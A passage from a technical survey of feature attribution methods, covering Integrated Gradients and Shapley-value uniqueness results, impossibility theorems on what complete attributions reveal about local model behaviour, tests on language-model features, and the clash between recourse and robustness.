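$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\big[(x_1+x_2)^2-x_1^2-x_2^2\big].$$

At the input $(1,2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, proportionality divides the 9 points of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ into 3 for the first feature and 6 for the second. The squares $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ each depend on one feature, so those features receive 1 and 4 points for them. Subtracting these from 3 and 6 and halving the results gives each feature 1 point, which matches IG's attribution for the product $x_1x_2$. Every polynomial can be decomposed in this way, so anyone who accepts the 4-to-3 division for the bank's model, along with ASI and linearity, must also accept IG for polynomials.

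Sundararajan and Najmi also defend proportionality on the practical ground that it leads to a smooth path. With a black baseline, the points on IG's path are darker versions of the image, while computing the Shapley value requires running the network on images in which some pixels are black and others are at full brightness. This argument is about which inputs a network can handle sensibly, so its strength depends on the network's training data. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that any single method is best. They note that Friedman and Moulin had already shown that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and they treat IG's distinctive axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable.

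## A narrow class on which the main methods agree

The theorems in the previous section single out IG only by assuming a single path or adding an axiom that the Shapley value violates. Sun and Sundararajan instead looked for a class of functions on which less contentious axioms are enough. On that class, IG and the Shapley value of the single-baseline game give the same attributions. Their paper appeared six years before IG and uses the names from cost sharing, calling what is now IG the Aumann-Shapley method and the single-baseline Shapley value the Shapley-Shubik method.

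### Multilinear and separable functions

A function is *multilinear* if it is a weighted sum of products in which no feature occurs twice:

$$f(x)=\sum_{I\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}}c_I\prod_{i\in I}x_i.$$

For example, $x_1x_2+3x_2x_3$ is multilinear and $x_1^2x_2$ isn't. A function is *additively separable* if it is a sum of one-feature functions of any shape, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Sun and Sundararajan's class consists of all sums of a multilinear and a separable function. It contains $(x_1+x_2)^2$, which is $x_1^2+x_2^2+2x_1x_2$, but not $(x_1+x_2)^3$, whose expansion includes $3x_1^2x_2$. A smooth function $f$ belongs to the class exactly when $\partial^3 f/\partial x_i^2\partial x_j=0$ for every pair of different features, which means that the strength of the interaction between two features can't depend on the value of either.

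Additivity, dummy and completeness already determine the attributions for the separable part. Together they imply separability, so feature $i$ gets $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x_i')$.

### The uniqueness theorem

For the whole class, Sun and Sundararajan prove that exactly one complete method satisfies additivity, dummy, affine scale invariance (ASI) and two further axioms. *Conditional nonnegativity* applies the idea of NDP to one feature at a time. Suppose $f$ never decreases as feature $i$ increases, anywhere in the box between baseline and input. Then the attribution to $i$ can't be negative if $i$ rises from baseline to input, or positive if it falls. *Anonymity* requires that relabelling the features only relabels the attributions.

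The proof for multilinear functions starts by deriving linearity from additivity and conditional nonnegativity. Additivity alone ensures that multiplying a function by a rational number multiplies its attributions by the same number, and conditional nonnegativity extends this to irrational numbers. A linear method is then determined by its values on the products. Completeness and dummy still leave many of these values undetermined, as in the ladder of classes.

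A *random-order method* draws an order of the features at random, switches them from baseline to input in that order, and credits each feature with its average effect on the output. The Shapley value gives all orders the same probability, while other random-order methods use other distributions. Sun and Sundararajan show that random-order methods have as many free values as the linear ones and correspond to them one to one, if we allow negative "probabilities". For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the first feature's share $p$ is the probability that it switches second. The method with $p=7$ therefore corresponds to "probabilities" of 7 and −6.

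Conditional nonnegativity excludes the negative values. For $x_1x_2$, it requires $p\ge0$. The function $x_1(1-x_2)$ also rises with $x_1$, and its first feature gets $1-p$, so $p\le1$. With more features, Sun and Sundararajan construct a similar test function for each possible step in an order.

Every monotone path method therefore acts on multilinear functions like a random-order method. For example, the curved path in the previous section gave $x_1x_2$ the attributions $(\tfrac25,\tfrac85)$ at the input $(1,2)$. A random-order method that switches $x_1$ after $x_2$ with probability $\tfrac15$ gives the same attributions. Path methods normally use information from inside the box, but for a multilinear function the corner values already determine that information.

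The distribution of orders could still vary with the baseline and input. ASI prevents this because any case in which all features change can be shifted and rescaled into the case from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$. Anonymity then leaves only the attributions that come from giving every order the same probability.

Sun and Sundararajan's axioms leave a small gap. Their version of ASI allows rescaling only by positive factors, which never turns a rising feature into a falling one. A method could therefore switch all the rising features first and then all the falling ones, average over the orders within each group, and still satisfy the five axioms. The version of ASI in the previous section closes the gap by also allowing negative factors.

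IG also satisfies the five axioms, so it must equal the Shapley value on this class. Under the rule for products that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe, IG divides a product among its variables in proportion to their exponents. In a multilinear function these exponents are all 1, so the variables in each product receive equal shares, as they do under the Shapley value.

Sun and Sundararajan trace part of this to Guillermo Owen, who in 1972 associated a multilinear function with every cooperative game and showed that applying the Aumann-Shapley method to this function gives the game's Shapley value. The single-baseline Shapley value of any model is therefore the IG attribution of the multilinear model with the same outputs at the corners. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the multilinear model is $x_1x_2/3$. Its IG attributions are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while those of the minimum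 are $(1,0)$.

### Who made spending rise?

Sun and Sundararajan's main example is a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, these three factors go from $(4,1,1)$ to $(5,12,1.5)$, and spending rises from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department influences the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price, so the firm might want to divide the rise of 86 among the two departments and the exchange rate when it sets bonuses.

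One might multiply each factor's change by the partial derivative at the final values. This gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, or 130.5 in total, which is far too much. To see why, let $u$, $v$ and $w$ run from 0 to 1 as the amount, price and exchange rate move from their old values to their new ones. Spending is then

$$(4+u)(1+11v)(1+\tfrac12w)=4+u+44v+2w+11uv+\tfrac12uw+22vw+\tfrac{11}2uvw.$$

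The derivatives at the end credit each factor with every term it appears in, so they count the terms with two factors twice and the last term three times. The derivatives at the start leave out these joint terms. The unique method divides each joint term equally among its factors, so the price gets $44+\tfrac{11}2+\tfrac{22}2+\tfrac{11}6\approx62.33$.

| Factor | Derivative at the start × change | Derivative at the end × change | Unique method |
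|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 | 18 | 8.58 |
| Price | 44 | 82.5 | 62.33 |
| Exchange rate | 2 | 30 | 15.08 |
| Total | 47 | 130.5 | 86 |

The last column is rounded. The first two columns also show what each factor would get if it switched always first or always last.

Anonymity looks like the weakest axiom here. Sun and Sundararajan see no reason in advance to treat the variables differently, but in their example nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. The firm could reasonably judge both departments at the old rate by always switching the exchange rate last. The attributions would then be 6.5 for the amount, 49.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. This rule satisfies the other four axioms, and under it the firm would judge the procurement department much more leniently.

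The theorem also takes the choice of features as given. In another of Sun and Sundararajan's examples, an advertiser pays for clicks on search ads and on ads on other websites. From one period to the next, search ads stay at 100 clicks, but their price per click doubles from $1 to $2. The price per click on the other ads doubles from 1 cent to 2 cents, and their clicks increase from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises by $299. If the two prices and the two numbers of clicks are separate features, the unique method attributes $150.50 of the rise to the prices. If the features are instead the total number of clicks and the average price, it attributes about −$2,397 to the average price. The average price fell because most clicks are now cheap ones. Both formulas are multilinear and describe the same spending. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the first analysis, in which higher prices increase spending,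 but none of the five axioms supports that choice over the other.

### The converse

Sun and Sundararajan also prove that IG and the Shapley value agree for *all* baselines and inputs only if the function belongs to their class. With two features, the straight line from baseline to input cuts the box into two triangles. Let $T_1$ be the triangle next to the edge path that switches feature 2 first, and $T_2$ the other one. If both features rise, the difference between the two methods is

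$$\mathrm{IG}_2-\phi_2=\frac12\left(\iint_{T_1}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}-\iint_{T_2}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}\right).$$

The two integrals cancel on every box exactly when the mixed derivative, which measures the strength of the interaction, is constant. For $x_1^2x_2$ on the unit square, the integrals are $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, which is why IG's share of $\tfrac13$ for the second feature differs from the Shapley value's $\tfrac12$.

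Both methods satisfy the five axioms on all smooth functions. A class that includes a smooth function outside Sun and Sundararajan's class therefore allows at least two methods, and users need another axiom, such as proportionality or demand monotonicity, to choose between them. Within Sun and Sundararajan's class, these two axioms don't conflict. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$ at $(5,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, both methods give $(30,6)$, although they give different attributions for $(x_1+x_2)^3$.

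Sun and Sundararajan note that the converse depends on allowing every baseline. Practitioners often use one baseline, such as a black image, for all inputs, and the methods then agree on more functions. With a zero baseline, they agree at every input for any polynomial in which each product raises all its features to the same power, such as $x_1^2x_2^2$. But for this example with baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, IG gives $(\tfrac76,\tfrac{17}6)$ and the Shapley value gives $(\tfrac32,\tfrac52)$.

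The class is very narrow for ReLU networks. Within each linear region of such a network, all mixed derivatives are zero. A multilinear function whose mixed derivatives vanish on any region has no products, so a ReLU network belongs to the class only if it is separable. The converse result, that IG and the Shapley value agree for every baseline and input only if the function is in the class, is stated for smooth functions, but it extends to ReLU networks if we smooth them slightly. So if any two features of a ReLU network interact, the two methods disagree for some baseline and input. How much they disagree depends on the interactions the network has learned.

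### Starting from indicator functions

Sun and Sundararajan use axioms to derive the attributions of simple products. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) instead choose the attributions of simple functions directly and keep only linearity and a continuity condition. These functions are indicators of boxes, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside.

They are partly motivated by a theorem that they read as a criticism of the usual axioms. Under the theorem, a complete, linear method that satisfies dummy gives each feature the gradient times the change in that feature, plus a remainder that is small if the model is nearly linear. They suggest that such methods could therefore share the known defects of multiplying gradients by inputs. For a nearly linear model, however, that product is close to the attribution one would want. Their bound on the remainder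 also grows with the number of features, and it assumes that models with similar outputs have similar attributions. IG violates this assumption. The function $\sin(n^2(x_1-x_2))/n$ is always within $1/n$ of zero, but its IG attributions from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ are $(n,-n)$.

Their construction for two features between 0 and 1 begins with the box $a<x_1\le b$, $c<x_2\le d$. If the input's first feature lies between $a$ and $b$, it gets $d-c$, and otherwise zero. If the second lies between $c$ and $d$, it gets $b-a$. The idea is that when the interval for one feature is wide, the condition on that feature excludes little, so the other condition matters more. Any continuous model is a limit of weighted sums of such indicators on ever finer grids. Linearity gives the attributions of the sums, and continuity those of the limit:

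$$A_1(x,f)=\int_0^1 f(x_1,y)\,dy,\qquad A_2(x,f)=\int_0^1 f(y,x_2)\,dy.$$

Each feature gets the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other one varies uniformly. Statisticians use this quantity in partial dependence plots. Other choices for the boxes give other known methods, including some that average over the data instead of uniformly.

For a ReLU network, the integral becomes a sum over the linear regions. Each region contributes its weight times the value of its linear formula at the region's centre of mass. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at the input $(\tfrac12,1)$. To compute the first feature's attribution, we hold that feature at $\tfrac12$ and let the other vary. The network is active for half of that range, and its output at the centre of the active half is $\tfrac14$, so the attribution is $\tfrac18$. In general the attribution is $x_1^2/2$, which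 is not piecewise linear even though the network is. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes a similar contrast for game-theoretic attributions, which are piecewise constant for decision trees but can be non-linear for ReLU networks, because a tree's regions are boxes and a ReLU network's generally aren't.

The rule for boxes violates dummy because, when a box covers the whole range of a feature, that feature can get a nonzero attribution even though the model ignores it. Suppose a model approves everyone with $x_1>\tfrac12$ and ignores $x_2$. For an approved applicant, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets $\tfrac12$. Likewise, for $f=x_1$ the second feature gets $\tfrac12$ at every input. Subtracting the model's average output from every attribution fixes this, but the attributions still don't satisfy completeness.

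Taimeskhanov and Garreau give up dummy and completeness because they consider them too restrictive. But the attributions chosen for boxes still determine whether these axioms hold, which is easy to overlook. Given linearity and continuity, dummy holds exactly when a feature gets zero for every box that covers its whole range. Completeness holds exactly when the attributions for each box sum to 1 if it contains only the input, to −1 if it contains only the baseline, and to 0 otherwise. If we instead take each box that contains the input and divide a total attribution of 1 equally among the features whose baseline values lie outside the box, we get the same attributions as the single-baseline Shapley value. Each such box gives a unanimity game of the kind used in Shapley's proof, although Shapley derived the equal division from axioms.

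Looking at simple functions is still a good way to find out what a method does. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) analyses methods by how they divide the terms of a Taylor expansion. One of these methods, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, multiplies the individual effects of certain features by a parameter $\alpha$. This conflicts with separability unless $\alpha$ is 1, and users might not notice the conflict from the propagation rules.

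Under linearity and continuity, the attributions chosen for box indicators determine those for every continuous model, because sums of box indicators can approximate any such model arbitrarily closely. Multilinear functions can't approximate $x_1^2x_2$ arbitrarily closely, so IG and the Shapley value can agree on all multilinear functions and still differ on $x_1^2x_2$. But IG violates the kind of continuity condition that the argument for boxes requires, so no choice of attributions for boxes can produce IG. Taimeskhanov and Garreau would like to choose among the remaining methods by optimizing an evaluation metric, such as the proportion of truly important features that a method finds. They do this for linear models whose important features are known, and acknowledge that such ground truth isn't always available.

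## Why complete attributions can say nothing about local behaviour in a rich class

The axioms in the previous sections concern how a method divides a change in output among the features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem is about how the output behaves near the input.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

The user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input $x$, for instance that the output rises with income there, or that it falls. Let $\mathcal F_0$ contain the models in the class that fit the first hypothesis, and $\mathcal F_1$ those that fit the second. The user sees only the attributions, and uses a rule $h$ that turns them into a probability of choosing the second hypothesis. With $\mu$ as the baseline distribution, two numbers measure how good the rule is:

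$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(A(x,\mu,f))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(A(x,\mu,f)).$$

Specificity is the probability of choosing correctly when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing correctly when the second is true. Both are worst cases, so a specificity of 0.9 means that the rule is correct for *every* rising model with probability at least 0.9. Someone who ignores the attributions and picks the second hypothesis with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$. These sum to 1 for any $p$, so the attributions help only if some rule has a sum greater than 1.

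### Two models with the same attribution

Take one feature, baseline 0 and input 1, and compare

$$f_\uparrow(z)=2z\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_\downarrow(z)=6z-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12).$$

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at ½ | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_\uparrow$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $f_\downarrow$ | 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Every complete method, including IG and the Shapley value, attributes $f(1)-f(0)=2$ to the only feature in both the rising model and the falling one. Any rule based on this attribution therefore chooses "falling" with the same probability $h(2)$ for both models. So the specificity is at most $1-h(2)$, the sensitivity is at most $h(2)$, and their sum is at most 1.

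One can build such pairs for any two local behaviours. Suppose the user cares about the values from $x-\delta$ to $x+\delta$, and let

$$b(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\delta-z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-x-\delta),$$

which is the distance from $z$ to that neighbourhood. Adding $t\,b$ to a one-feature function $f$ changes nothing inside the neighbourhood, but it changes the average output over the baselines. The attribution of the new function is

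$$f(x)-\mathbb E f(X)-t\,\mathbb E\,b(X).$$

If $\mathbb E\,b(X)$ is positive, we can choose $t$ to make the attribution equal any number. For example, the function $4-2z$ falls everywhere, and its attribution with baseline 0 is $-2$. With $\delta=\tfrac12$ we have $b(0)=\tfrac12$, so $t=-8$ raises the attribution to 2. The resulting function equals $f_\downarrow$ between 0 and 1.

The theorem's two assumptions make this construction possible. The baseline distribution must put some probability outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise changes out there don't affect the attribution. And the class must be rich enough to contain piecewise linear continuations of both local behaviours, that is, models that behave as one hypothesis describes near $x$ and follow suitable straight pieces elsewhere. For a complete and separable method, Bilodeau and colleagues then conclude that

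$$\mathrm{Sens}(h)+\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le1\qquad\text{for every rule }h.$$

Separability extends the argument from one feature to many. If a model depends only on income, separability and completeness assign income the whole difference from the average output and assign every other feature zero. The complete list of attributions is then the same for a rising and a falling model. SHAP satisfies separability when it draws absent features independently. The version with conditional expectations violates separability when features are correlated, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that version, but the one-feature argument still applies.

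To escape the theorem, a class has to exclude all pairs of models that have the same attributions but opposite local behaviour.

### Which restrictions help

In the class of linear models, a complete attribution determines local behaviour unless the input equals the average baseline. If $f(z)=wz+c$, the attribution is $w(x-\mathbb E X)$, and dividing it by $x-\mathbb E X$ gives the slope $w$.

A Lipschitz bound usually doesn't help. If the bound is 3 per unit, a model can still rise at that rate from 0 to $\tfrac45$ and then fall at 2 per unit, which gives $2.4-0.4=2$ at the input, the same as for $f_\uparrow$. An attribution of 2 proves that the model is rising at the input only if the bound is 2, because the model must then rise at the maximum rate all the way.

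A bound on curvature constrains local behaviour more. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then the slope at 1 differs from the average slope between 0 and 1 by at most $\beta/2$. The average slope is 2, so any $\beta$ below 4 guarantees that the model is rising at 1. The guarantee fails at $\beta=4$, because the parabola $2-2(1-z)^2$ meets that bound and is flat at 1. But no such bound holds for ReLU networks, because their slope jumps at creases.

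Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, find the same division with a broader definition of what a user might learn. They start from the models in the class that agree with the given prediction at $x$, and ask whether the explanation narrows down how these models could behave on a random sample of other points. They call an explanation uninformative if, with probability 1, it rules out no pattern of outputs on the sample. This is a weak requirement for being informative, since ruling something out in a tiny neighbourhood of $x$ is enough.

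| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $x$ | smooth functions with a bound on the gradient only; all polynomials | functions with bounds on gradient and curvature; polynomials of bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | decision trees of bounded depth |

The gradient fails on the larger classes because small, rapid oscillations in a function can greatly change its slope. The function $2z+0.01\sin(1000z)$ stays within 0.01 of $2z$, but its slope ranges from $-8$ to 12. So although the gradient gives the right answer for both $f_\uparrow$ and $f_\downarrow$, a user who wants to know the effect of a change of noticeable size can't rely on it either.

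The second entry for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP works best on sums of one-feature functions. For these models, it gives each feature the value of its own function at $x$ minus that function's average. But a deep tree can take a completely different value right next to $x$, so its value at $x$ tells us nothing reliable about nearby points. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and if fitting a sample takes all of them, the tree can't also be adjusted to produce arbitrary SHAP values.

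Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for gradients and SHAP hold even when the user receives explanations for any finite number of inputs. They also note that restricting the class too far makes explanations uninformative again. For example, if all the models are linear with slope 1 in every feature, the gradient adds nothing to what the user already knew.

### A class with a single free number

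Attributions can mislead even in a tiny class, such as the functions $ax^n-x$ with a fixed power $n$, so the problem is not limited to strange functions in enormous classes.

Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and $a$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The attribution is $a-1$, and the slope at the input is $na-1$. When $a$ is between $\tfrac1n$ and 1, the attribution is negative although the function is rising at the input. This happens in 25% of cases for $n=2$, 45% for $n=10$, and nearly half for very large $n$.

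This example is weaker than the theorem because it defeats only the obvious way of using the attribution, while the theorem rules out every way. A user who knows $n$ can add 1 to the attribution to get $a$, and then compute the slope exactly. But hardly anyone does this. People read a negative attribution to mean that the feature lowers the output, and in this class that reading is often wrong, even though nobody chose the functions to mislead.

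### What happens in trained networks

Both the theorem and the results of Günther and colleagues are about guarantees. If $f_\downarrow$ belongs to the class, no rule can have both high worst-case sensitivity and high worst-case specificity, but a rule might still be right nearly always if training rarely produces functions like $f_\downarrow$. Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty, and they leave explanations that only make some behaviour improbable to future work.

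SHAP and IG can fail to describe local behaviour even when no adversary has designed the network. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) trained networks on tabular and image data and tested how well attributions could be used to answer questions about local behaviour. SHAP and IG performed close to chance. Gradients sometimes did better, as one would expect for a question about small changes. The networks were small by the standards of the time.

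The main example in Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, is also a trained model, which predicts heart disease. Among patients who resemble a particular patient, the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients. A doctor would probably infer that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at an older age. But when Günther and colleagues varied only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell.

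The plot misleads because it shows only the attribution of age, while the attributions of other features may also depend on age. For instance, chest pain during exercise might raise the model's predicted risk only at certain ages, so changing the age would also change the attribution of chest pain. A plot of SHAP values is a safe guide to how the output would change only for additive models, where each feature's attribution depends on that feature alone.

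A model may be nearly additive among similar patients without being additive everywhere. Günther and colleagues prove that if each of $d$ attributions has an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in some region once its own feature is fixed, then an additive model approximates $f$ there with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this bound is 0.01, so the typical error could be up to 0.1, which is fairly large if the output is a probability.

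Günther and colleagues argue that the applicant can't assume a bank would avoid a model that behaves so oddly. The attribution is the same whether the model is well behaved or not, so any confidence in it has to come from other knowledge about the model. Trained networks have structure that arbitrary piecewise linear functions lack, but one has to show that it excludes pairs like $f_\uparrow$ and $f_\downarrow$.

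### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can test its local behaviour directly instead of inferring it from attributions. For $f_\uparrow$ and $f_\downarrow$, it's enough to compute the output at 1 and at 1.1. The output of $f_\uparrow$ rises from 2 to 2.2, and that of $f_\downarrow$ falls from 2 to 1.8.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose this as the general alternative. The user states the question precisely, evaluates the model at points near the input, and answers from the outputs. Testing 2,000 points for each of ten features, for example, takes 20,000 evaluations. That is far more than IG needs but similar to exact Shapley values, since ten features have 1,024 subsets and averaging over just 20 baseline points takes about 20,000 evaluations. Either calculation is quick for a small loan model, but 20,000 runs per explanation would take a lot of computation for a large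 language model.

A finite number of queries can miss a small region where the model behaves differently. If that region fills 0.1% of the neighbourhood, 2,000 random points have about a 14% chance of all missing it. But the user can calculate this risk in advance and reduce it with more queries, whereas computing an attribution more precisely wouldn't distinguish $f_\uparrow$ from $f_\downarrow$.

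The applicant usually can't query the bank's model, so the bank has to do it. For the heart-disease model, the explanation card that Günther and colleagues propose shows the SHAP values of the patient and the 50 most similar patients. It also shows the largest and smallest changes in prediction that result from varying the age of any of them. If these two changes are far apart, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to read the SHAP values as predicted changes. If they are close together, the queries have confirmed that this reading is roughly right around that patient.

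### Is local change what attributions are for?

A defender of SHAP or IG can object that the theorem is about the wrong question, because completeness concerns the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline. If the applicant asks why their score is 2 points higher than that of someone with no income, "income accounts for 2 points" is correct for both $f_\uparrow$ and $f_\downarrow$. The axioms don't imply that this number also describes the effect of a small change from the present income.

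*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a feature's Shapley value changes sign while the model's slope stays the same. The model is $x_1-x_2^2$, the features are independent, and a person's second feature is 4. The Shapley value of that feature is $\mathbb E[X_2^2]-16$. If other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, this is $13-16=-3$. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is $28-16=12$. The slope in the second feature is $-8$ in both cases, since neither the model nor the person has changed. Both Shapley values correctly compare the person with other people, but the person needs the sign of the slope to decide whether to raise or lower the feature, and only the first value has that sign.

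This defence is sound within its limits, but people do use attributions to predict the effects of changes. *P²CE* (2026) presents an algorithm that searches for changes a person could make to get a better decision. To save time, it uses SHAP values to estimate the best output still reachable, and abandons a line of search if the estimate is too low. The estimate is the sum of the current attributions of the features already settled and the highest attribution each remaining feature can have.

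Interactions can make this estimate too low. Suppose the loan score is $x_1x_2$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and the applicant is at $(1,0)$ with the first feature settled. The first feature's current attribution is 0, and the second feature's highest possible attribution is $\tfrac12$. The estimate is therefore $\tfrac12$, although changing the second feature would raise the score to 1. If approval required a score of 0.8, the algorithm would miss the only change that would lead to approval. Separate impossibility theorems also apply to attributions meant to guide such changes.

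Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function for which this fails. The data lie on a ring, where the function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the function at points off the ring, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that cancel the effect.

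Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a remedy that doesn't restrict the model class. They consider every combination of feature values, with each feature varying independently over its own range. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at all these points exactly when the function ignores that feature on them. In practice, one shuffles each column of the dataset separately before computing the SHAP values. The theorem holds for essentially any function because it concerns only whether the function depends on the feature at all, and it uses attributions from all the points instead of one.

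Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to linear models, but attributions for these models can still mislead a user who asks about the world instead of the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose repayment depends on true income, $x_1$ is reported income, and $x_2$ is the reporting error, which is unrelated to true income. The model $x_1-x_2$ recovers true income exactly. SHAP and IG both give $x_2$ a nonzero attribution, which is correct about the model, but someone looking for features associated with repayment would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is one of them.

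Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating an explanation as a statistic of a complicated function. The mean of a list of numbers does not show whether the last number is larger than the one before it, and nobody considers the mean defective for that reason. But statisticians have long explained what a mean can be used for, while papers on explanation methods rarely discuss how the numbers these methods produce relate to the questions people ask.

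### Tests on larger models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have moved from small classifiers to language models, and they mostly study features inside the network instead of its inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies features of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to recognize positive and negative film reviews from these features, and computed attributions for the probes. They then increased each of 116 features in the language model and measured how much this shifted its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

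For the non-linear probe, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the size of its measured effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and IG. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.05, neither significantly different from zero. The attribution methods agreed much better with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), so their agreement was not evidence that they were right about the effects.

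These low figures don't all count against the methods, because the attributions explained the probe, while the effects were measured on the language model, which may use the same features differently. The linear probe gives clearer evidence. Its weights correlated with the direction of the measured effects at 0.41, while SHAP and IG, which are identical for a linear model, correlated at −0.05. The SHAP value here is the weight times the feature's deviation from its average. This comparison averaged the values over many reviews, so the deviations nearly cancelled and the remaining sign was largely accidental. Predicting the effect of increasing a feature requires the probe's slope, which is the weight.

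Attributions do better at finding the parts of a network that matter for a task. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five language models, the best methods for this were attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that one of the two best attribution methods on the benchmark is a version of IG. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that IG scores about 0.5 on an extended version of the benchmark that includes Llama and Qwen models, while choosing components at random scores 0.02 to 0.06.

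This success is compatible with the theorem. The benchmark's version of IG compares the original input with a counterfactual one to find which components account for the difference in the model's behaviour. That difference is much closer to what completeness measures than the effect of a small change is.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a specified family of interventions, and it requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states. By this standard, gradients fail because they describe tiny changes when people have larger ones in mind, and methods that remove features fail because the baseline is unlike the training data.

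Even with the intervention fixed, a good test result may be consistent with several different attributions. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop with the highest gradient attribution changed the network's decision in about half of the steps. IG and a third method, DeepLIFT, came within 0.02 of the gradient on this measure, yet the three methods differed on which kind of feature mattered most.

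## Impossibility results from recourse, stability and equally good models

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires two models that have the same attributions but behave differently near the input, while other impossibility theorems require only one model. This difference determines what a restriction on the model class must exclude for a theorem to no longer apply.

### One bad function or a clashing pair

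Suppose completeness had no baseline, so that the attributions had to add up to the output $f(x)$ itself. Taimeskhanov and Garreau report that this requirement leads to a contradiction. A model that always outputs 1 is enough to produce one, since dummy gives every feature zero but the attributions have to sum to 1. Excluding constant models removes that contradiction. Another remains if the class contains $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1+1$, $x_2+1$ and $x_1+x_2+1$. In the first four, the only feature that matters gets the whole output. Additivity then gives two different answers for the fifth:

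$$A(x_1+1)+A(x_2)=(x_1+1,\;x_2),\qquad A(x_1)+A(x_2+1)=(x_1,\;x_2+1).$$

The conflict comes from additivity, which links these five models, and it arises only when all five are included.

If no axiom compares models, a method can treat each model separately. $S(\mathcal C)$ is then empty exactly when $S(\{f\})$ is empty for some $f$ in $\mathcal C$, and excluding every such $f$ removes the impossibility. If some requirement does connect the models, $S(\mathcal C)$ can be empty even when $S(\{f\})$ is nonempty for every $f$ in $\mathcal C$.

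### Attributions as advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove an impossibility that needs only one function. They read an attribution as a direction in which the user should move. The user can move by a distance of at most $\delta$ and has a goal, such as raising the score by at least $\tau$. *Recourse sensitivity* requires that whenever the user can reach the goal, the attribution points towards some reachable input $y$ that achieves it:

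$$A(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0.$$

If the goal cannot be reached, the attribution can be anything. *Robustness* requires the attribution to be continuous in $x$, so that similar people get similar advice.

Each axiom is easy to satisfy alone. An attribution that points to the nearest input that achieves the goal provides recourse, and a constant attribution is continuous. But for every $\delta$ and every non-trivial goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the move, Fokkema and colleagues construct a continuous $f$ for which no attribution satisfies both axioms.

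The function $f(x)=x^2$ shows why. Suppose the user can change $x$ by at most 1 and wants the output to rise by at least $\tfrac12$. Moving left by 1 raises the output by $1-2x$, which is enough if $x\le\tfrac14$. Moving right by 1 is enough if $x\ge-\tfrac14$. The attribution therefore has to be negative below $-\tfrac14$, where only moving left works, and positive above $\tfrac14$, where only moving right works. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where users can still reach the goal but the attribution gives them no direction to move in.

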